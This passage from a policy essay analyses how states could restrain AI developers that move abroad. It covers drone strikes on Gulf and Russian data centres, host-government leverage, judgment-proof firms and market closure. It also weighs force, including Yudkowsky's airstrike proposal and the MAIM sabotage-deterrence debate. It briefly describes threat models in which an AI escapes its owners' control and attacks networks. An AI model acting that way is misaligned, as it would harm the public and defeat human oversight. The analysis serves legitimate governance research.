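Trump's tax threat gives some support to Woodruff's argument at its weakest point, the case of a company that moves abroad gradually, one new site at a time. Trump objected to that kind of move even though the site was in a friendly country. But he had also arranged the Gulf deals of 2025, and he did not say whether the tax would apply there. A policy that penalised sites in Finland but spared those in Abu Dhabi would push developers away from a country with an active regulator and towards one where approval is quick.

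### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in response to an American military operation. Brookings reports that the attacks damaged the structures, interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.

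An attacker can put a large cluster out of action without hitting the computers, by destroying the cooling equipment, transformers or generators. Large transformers are especially slow to replace, with waits now averaging more than two years in North America. A bookmaker whose server burned down, by contrast, could rent another the same day. Owners can reinforce the building, put it underground or surround it with air defences, but Brookings doubts that these would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. It also points out that a host cannot guarantee a site's physical safety by signing an agreement.

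The Carnegie Endowment estimated how a war would change the value of a data centre in the UAE over its lifetime, compared with one in the United States:

| Scenario | Building delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | War insurance per year | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% lower |
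| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% of capital cost | 7.8% lower |

A difference of 8 percent might send an ordinary investor elsewhere, but probably not a developer that badly wanted to avoid its home state's rules. The long-war case may also be too mild, because one estimate Carnegie cites put the price of cover after the fighting began at $5 million per $100 million insured. Insurance would pay for the damaged machines but could not give back the months lost, so a project with a single site might lose its place at the frontier overnight.

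Iran attacked these sites as part of a wider war, not to stop anyone from training a model. The Brookings paper mainly sets out questions for later research and does not estimate how likely further attacks are. Still, the strikes show that a data centre can become a target because of its owner's nationality or its customers, whatever the host country has promised. A company that moved to a neutral country and cut its ties with the US military might be at less risk of such an attack.

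### What protection costs the developer

A powerful host can refuse extradition, keep the site's electricity records secret and put air defences around it, but the same powers let it take control of the project. Brookings warns that host governments may have legal authority to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that insiders or foreign intelligence services could steal model weights. Its concern is for American companies and American security, but a developer that had fallen out with its home government would be even more exposed, because it could hardly expect diplomatic help from that government.

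After Western sanctions in 2022 required foreign leasing companies to take back their planes from Russia, the Russian government let its airlines register and keep them. The owners lost control of about 400 aircraft worth roughly $10 billion. The planes still needed Western spare parts, but Russian airlines kept many flying for years with smuggled parts and careful repairs. A government that seized an AI data centre could likewise keep using the chips after the manufacturer stopped supporting them.

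Even a friendly host gains bargaining power once the data centre is built. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can demand generous terms before it digs, because it can still go elsewhere, but after it has paid for the mine the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a government can more easily inspect and negotiate with a data centre company that has sunk capital in the country. It can also make the company work with local partners or share its knowledge. So Latin American governments may have little bargaining power while companies are choosing a site and much more five years later.

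A host would have less leverage over an AI data centre than over a mine. About 80 percent of the capital cost of a current AI data centre goes on computers and other IT equipment, which the owner could ship out with the host's consent and the right export licences. The chips also lose their value within three to six years, so a developer that expected trouble could delay buying the next generation or install it elsewhere. The host would therefore have to keep the developer reasonably content. It would have the most leverage during a training run, when moving the machines would delay the work by months.

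A developer that rents computing power can leave a country without abandoning a data center it paid for. But if it rents from a company like Humain, which the Saudi state owns, one government controls the computers, the electricity supply and the police. Binance could move from Tokyo to Malta when Japan's regulator became unfriendly, but a developer halfway through a training run in Riyadh would need the Saudi government's goodwill to finish it.

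Some founders would accept that risk, particularly if they and the host wanted the same model. A quarrel between the founders and the host might give the home state an informant or a chance to bargain. It might also leave the computers and the unfinished model with the host government, which had never agreed to the safety rule.

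## Why one-time catastrophic harm changes enforcement

Cutting off chips, extraditing executives and pressuring a host government can each take months or years. The United States could tolerate such delays with BetonSports and Binance because their harm came in small amounts and largely stopped once the authorities reached them. A frontier AI model might do its worst damage in a single event, and enforcement against the developer afterwards would prevent much less harm.

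### Harm that accumulates and harm that happens once

People can sometimes get lost money back. When FTX, a crypto exchange based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of customers' money was missing. The lawyers who took over the company later recovered enough to pay most customers what their accounts had been worth in dollars on the day it failed. Some of the harm from gambling and fraud is permanent, since debts break up families and drive some people to suicide. But these harms happen in separate cases, so closing the business after some people have been hurt still protects others.

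Waiting for harm also makes enforcement cheaper, as Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Safety regulators check firms whether or not they have hurt anyone, while a court applying negligence law examines a firm's conduct only after an accident. The court can therefore ignore most firms and look more closely at the few that cause harm. For ordinary risks, then, it may be sensible for a state to act late.

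An illustration with invented numbers shows what changes when the harm can happen only once. Suppose an offshore betting site costs a country's residents $10 million a month. An AI project abroad costs them nothing in most months, but each month it has a 2 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that the disaster happens within *t* months is:

chance of disaster = 1 − 0.98^t

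| Time until the state stops it | Harm done by the betting site | Chance that the AI project has caused the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $30 million | 6% |
| 12 months | $120 million | 22% |
| 24 months | $240 million | 38% |
| 72 months | $720 million | 77% |

A state that closes the betting site after 24 months can still try to recover some of the $240 million. If it takes 24 months to close the AI project, there is a 38 percent chance that the disaster has already happened and a 62 percent chance that the state has ended the danger in time. Over those 24 months, the AI project does more expected harm than the betting site if the disaster would cost more than about $625 million, which is a low figure for a catastrophe. The delay in the last row is slightly shorter than the time between Binance's launch and its guilty plea.

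The real risk would probably vary from month to month. A half-trained model is likely to be fairly harmless, and the danger may rise sharply when its owners start using the finished one. The home state would then have something closer to a deadline. Acting in the second month of a three-month training run might remove nearly all the risk, but acting in the fourth month, after training had finished, might achieve very little if the owners had already copied the weights elsewhere.

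### Why fines and damages are too weak a threat

Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, but they can prevent it if a firm fears them enough to be careful. This works less well when the harm could exceed the firm's value. Lawyers call someone who could not pay what a court ordered "judgment-proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how such a firm would behave.

In his model, a firm chooses how much care to take, at a cost of *x*. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it takes more care. If an accident would cause a loss of *L*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises:

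x + p(x) × L

But a firm with assets of *y* cannot lose more than *y*. If *y* is smaller than *L*, and the firm cares only about its average financial result, it will minimise this instead:

x + p(x) × y

Suppose a developer has assets of $40 billion and could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. A safeguard that made the accident one percentage point less likely would be worth $10 billion to society but only $400 million to the developer, which can lose no more than its assets. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. In Shavell's model, a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

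The same limit can lead a firm to start a project it should not have started. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The problem is smaller under negligence law than under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for an accident however careful it was. Under negligence law, a firm can avoid liability completely by taking proper care, so it has a stronger reason to be careful.

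How many AI companies could pay for an accident depends on its size. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, at least given their finances in mid-2025. OpenAI might have been able to raise the money, unless its investors had tried to pull out.

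Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, was surprised to conclude that this was not the main thing distorting AI companies' incentives. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. If he is right, larger fines would do little to restrain a founder who is sure nothing will go wrong.

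Some accidents cost far more than $20 billion. The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident has passed 23 trillion yen, or roughly $150 billion. The plant's owner, Tepco, survived only because the state took control of it and advanced the money for compensation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear power, points out that a legal cap on what a company must pay does not limit the harm an accident can do. If an AI disaster killed a large part of humanity, nobody could pay compensation for the harm, and there might be no court to hear the claim.

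Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for deciding whether to control a risk beforehand or leave it to the courts. Two are whether the firm could pay for the harm and whether its victims would manage to sue it. Both favour regulation when a developer could cause a catastrophe too large to pay for and has moved abroad, where it is harder to sue. The other two are whether the firm or the regulator understands the risk better, and what each system costs to run. These may well favour the courts, because developers know more about their models than officials do and inspections cost money even when nothing is wrong.

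A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little and firms may escape paying. Using both is generally better. But for an extreme and permanent harm, firms' inability to pay seems likely to outweigh the other problems, because a regulator can correct mistaken rules, but nobody can collect more in damages than the firm owns.

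A developer that moves abroad therefore escapes the kind of control its home state most needs, and the state is left mainly with the threat of punishment after the harm is done.

Shavell's other remedies might recover some of this control. A government can require insurance, but a developer abroad could ignore the requirement. The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but only if the state can arrest them. The most useful remedy may be to make other parties liable for the harm, as courts sometimes do with a company's shareholders. Investors and cloud companies in the home state would then have a reason to check what a foreign project was doing before they helped it. Their assets are also limited, but together they have far more than one startup.

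### What closing a market would achieve

A market-access rule protects a country's customers. After BetonSports cut off its American bettors, it could not take any more of their money. But a developer that stops selling its model in a country may still endanger people there. If someone abroad used the model to design a contagious virus, or the model escaped its owners' control and attacked computer networks, the damage could reach countries where nobody had bought access to it. Forcing a betting site out of the market counts as a success, but forcing out an AI developer would leave the danger in place and remove much of the state's leverage over the company.

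Closing a market might still stop the project by cutting off its money, because developers pay for training with sales and investment. Trout puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and cites an estimate that it lost $5 billion that year. The company's own projections implied it could lose up to $14 billion in 2026. Investors covered such losses because they expected much larger sales later, and in March 2025 they valued the company at $300 billion. If the United States, the European Union and Japan all barred a developer from selling to their residents, investors would no longer expect such growth, and the developer would struggle to pay for its next data centre.

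This kind of pressure would work best on a company that needs to keep raising money, as most frontier developers do. It would have little effect on a project funded by a government that wanted the model for its own use. A very rich owner could also protect a project from it. In March 2025 investors valued Elon Musk's xAI at $80 billion, although its latest reported sales were running at about $100 million a year, and Musk was worth about $374 billion.

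A developer might also have raised enough money to finish a model before it left. At Epoch AI's figures for typical American costs, 100 MW of computers would cost a little over $200 million for three months. Experiments, failed runs and salaries could multiply that several times. Even so, a company that left with $5 billion in accounts its home state couldn't freeze would probably be able to finish a model after every large market had closed to it.

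A government could improve the rule by applying it to the whole company instead of to each product. To sell anything in the country, a developer would have to let inspectors see all its large training runs, wherever they took place. It could then no longer comply by selling a small model while training a dangerous one in private. But it could still give up the market, so the rule would restrain only developers that needed those sales.

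### Sanctions, sabotage and force

The possibility of catastrophe makes slow enforcement less useful, but it may also make governments willing to do much more. A state that believed a foreign project might kill millions of its citizens would consider measures, such as bombing, that no government would have used against a bookmaker in Costa Rica.

Sanctions are the mildest of these measures. A home state could freeze the developer's assets, punish banks or suppliers that dealt with it, and threaten companies in the host state with the same penalties. If it had misjudged the project, it could lift the sanctions and compensate the owners. But sanctions often take years to have much effect, and a project that had installed its chips and paid its bills in advance might be able to run for three months without foreign banks.

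The best-known proposal to use force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a March 2023 article for Time magazine. He thought that building an AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. In other fields people learn from their failures and try again, but he argued that after this failure nobody would be left to do so. Developers would have to succeed on the "first really critical try", which is rare in engineering.

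In his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he therefore proposed closing all large clusters of AI chips and limiting the computing power anyone could use to train a model, with no exception for governments or armies. The limit would fall as training methods improved. He also wanted countries to track every AI chip sold and make immediate agreements to stop the banned work from moving elsewhere. If a country outside the agreements built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

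Nussbaum begins his essay on offshore AI by reporting that most readers found Yudkowsky's proposal alarming or exaggerated. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his remedy could cause. He proposed seeking an international agreement first and using force only against a country that refused to join, but the objection still stands because the country most able to refuse might have nuclear weapons.

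The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Leaving aside the damage from the attack itself, force is worth using only if:

fall in the chance of an AI disaster × harm from the disaster > chance of war × harm from the war

In the invented example, stopping the project after three months instead of 24 cuts the chance of disaster from 38 percent to 6 percent. An airstrike that did this might be justified even if it carried a few percent chance of starting a terrible war. But if the monthly chance of disaster were 0.01 percent instead of 2 percent, stopping early would lower the total chance by only about 0.2 percentage points. An airstrike with a 1 percent chance of starting a war would then be worth it only if the AI disaster would be almost five times as bad as the war. Yudkowsky would say that extinction is worse than a war that leaves survivors, but anyone who thinks extinction very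 unlikely will probably reject his conclusion.

### Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI projects

A later proposal relied on threats between rival states and could start without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expected a great power to sabotage a rival close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. If each side knew that the other would act, neither would try to build it alone.

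Under the proposal, states would first spy on each other's projects, then covertly degrade training runs, and physically attack data centres only if milder steps failed. States have used both covert sabotage and force against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq responded by putting far more money and people into a secret programme. An AI developer that survived an attack might likewise hide its work better.

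Hendrycks and colleagues wrote mainly about rival governments, but their argument also applies to a relocated company if its host country protects it or wants the model for itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that frontier projects are easy to attack because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and depend on fragile supply chains. They would treat a large group of AI systems designing their successors without human help as an especially clear reason to act.

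Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026. In October that year, Ukrainian drones put three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex out of action, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. These attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can destroy a data centre. But they happened in wartime, so they are little guide to the consequences of attacking a country at peace.

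In his 2026 report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urges the United States to start preparing responses to Chinese AI development, up to strikes on data centres, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes warned that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*.

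### The risk of escalation or a mistake

The main objections to MAIM come from the research institute RAND. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed it as a plan for relations between the United States and China. Mazarr repeated their criticisms in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

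He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, particularly since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, which might produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* similarly argues that deterrence fails if states can't see each other's progress.

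A relocated project would be easier to attack than China's whole AI industry, because it might have only one site or a few. But it would be harder to identify, because satellite images do not show who is using a data centre. Suppose intelligence officers have narrowed the project's location to five similar sites. Hitting one at random would destroy the wrong building four times out of five, and hitting all five would destroy four that other people rely on, perhaps for hospital records or banking.

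Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of escalation comes from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think agreed steps and better monitoring would make a sudden attack less likely. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

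Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with critics about how much time a state would have. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that AI systems could improve themselves so quickly that rivals had only days or weeks to react. In that case, a state would have to attack before it had clear evidence, when a mistake is most likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. That might leave time to try sanctions and covert sabotage first.

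The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also has reservations, even though Yudkowsky helped to found it. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high if countries hold AI back by threatening sabotage, and low under an international system for halting dangerous work. The institute's researchers expect such threats to keep the peace only if projects stay visible and easy to disrupt. Security would need to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for rival governments to get in, and that balance would be hard to maintain.

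Another difficulty is that force would be most practical against small hosts that depended on American chips, and these would probably give way to economic pressure before anyone considered an airstrike. A powerful host could ignore the pressure, but it could also retaliate against a strike. Covert sabotage might delay a training run without forcing the host to respond publicly, but it would probably have to be repeated, and the developer would learn from each attempt how to defend itself.

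### If the catastrophic premise is wrong

Many people doubt that AI will cause a single, final disaster, and Trout notes that there is little consensus even among experts. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is so preoccupied with doomsday that it overlooks a real danger between nuclear powers. Anyone who shares this view has reason to worry more about airstrikes on data centres than about the AI being trained in them.

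Other sceptics expect serious harm but think it will come gradually. Mazarr predicts that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, so countries should prepare to absorb them and keep the benefits. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also RAND researchers, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should likewise become more resilient instead of trying to slow anyone's progress.

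If they are right, the history of gambling and finance is a much better guide. Nussbaum's comparison with money laundering assumes harm of this kind, such as election misinformation, which continues for years and which governments reduce but never quite stop. A state could learn from the first incidents, fine the companies responsible and close its market to the worst of them. A two-year delay would be damaging, but acting would still prevent later harm.

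Even gradual progress could bring very large disasters. Mazarr himself expects AI to help people create lethal pathogens or attack critical infrastructure, and calls some of these possibilities "profoundly dangerous". A pandemic that killed a million people would be irreversible for them and their families. Speed would matter a great deal, but governments would survive and have a chance to learn from the disaster and tighten their rules before the next one.

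A sceptic also has to consider the size of the possible harm as well as its likelihood. If an AI project has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster each month, it has about a 0.24 percent chance of causing one within two years. Its expected harm would equal the betting site's $240 million if the disaster cost about $100 billion. Covid-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so someone who thought a relocated project had even that small a chance of causing a comparable pandemic would have good reason to want it stopped early.
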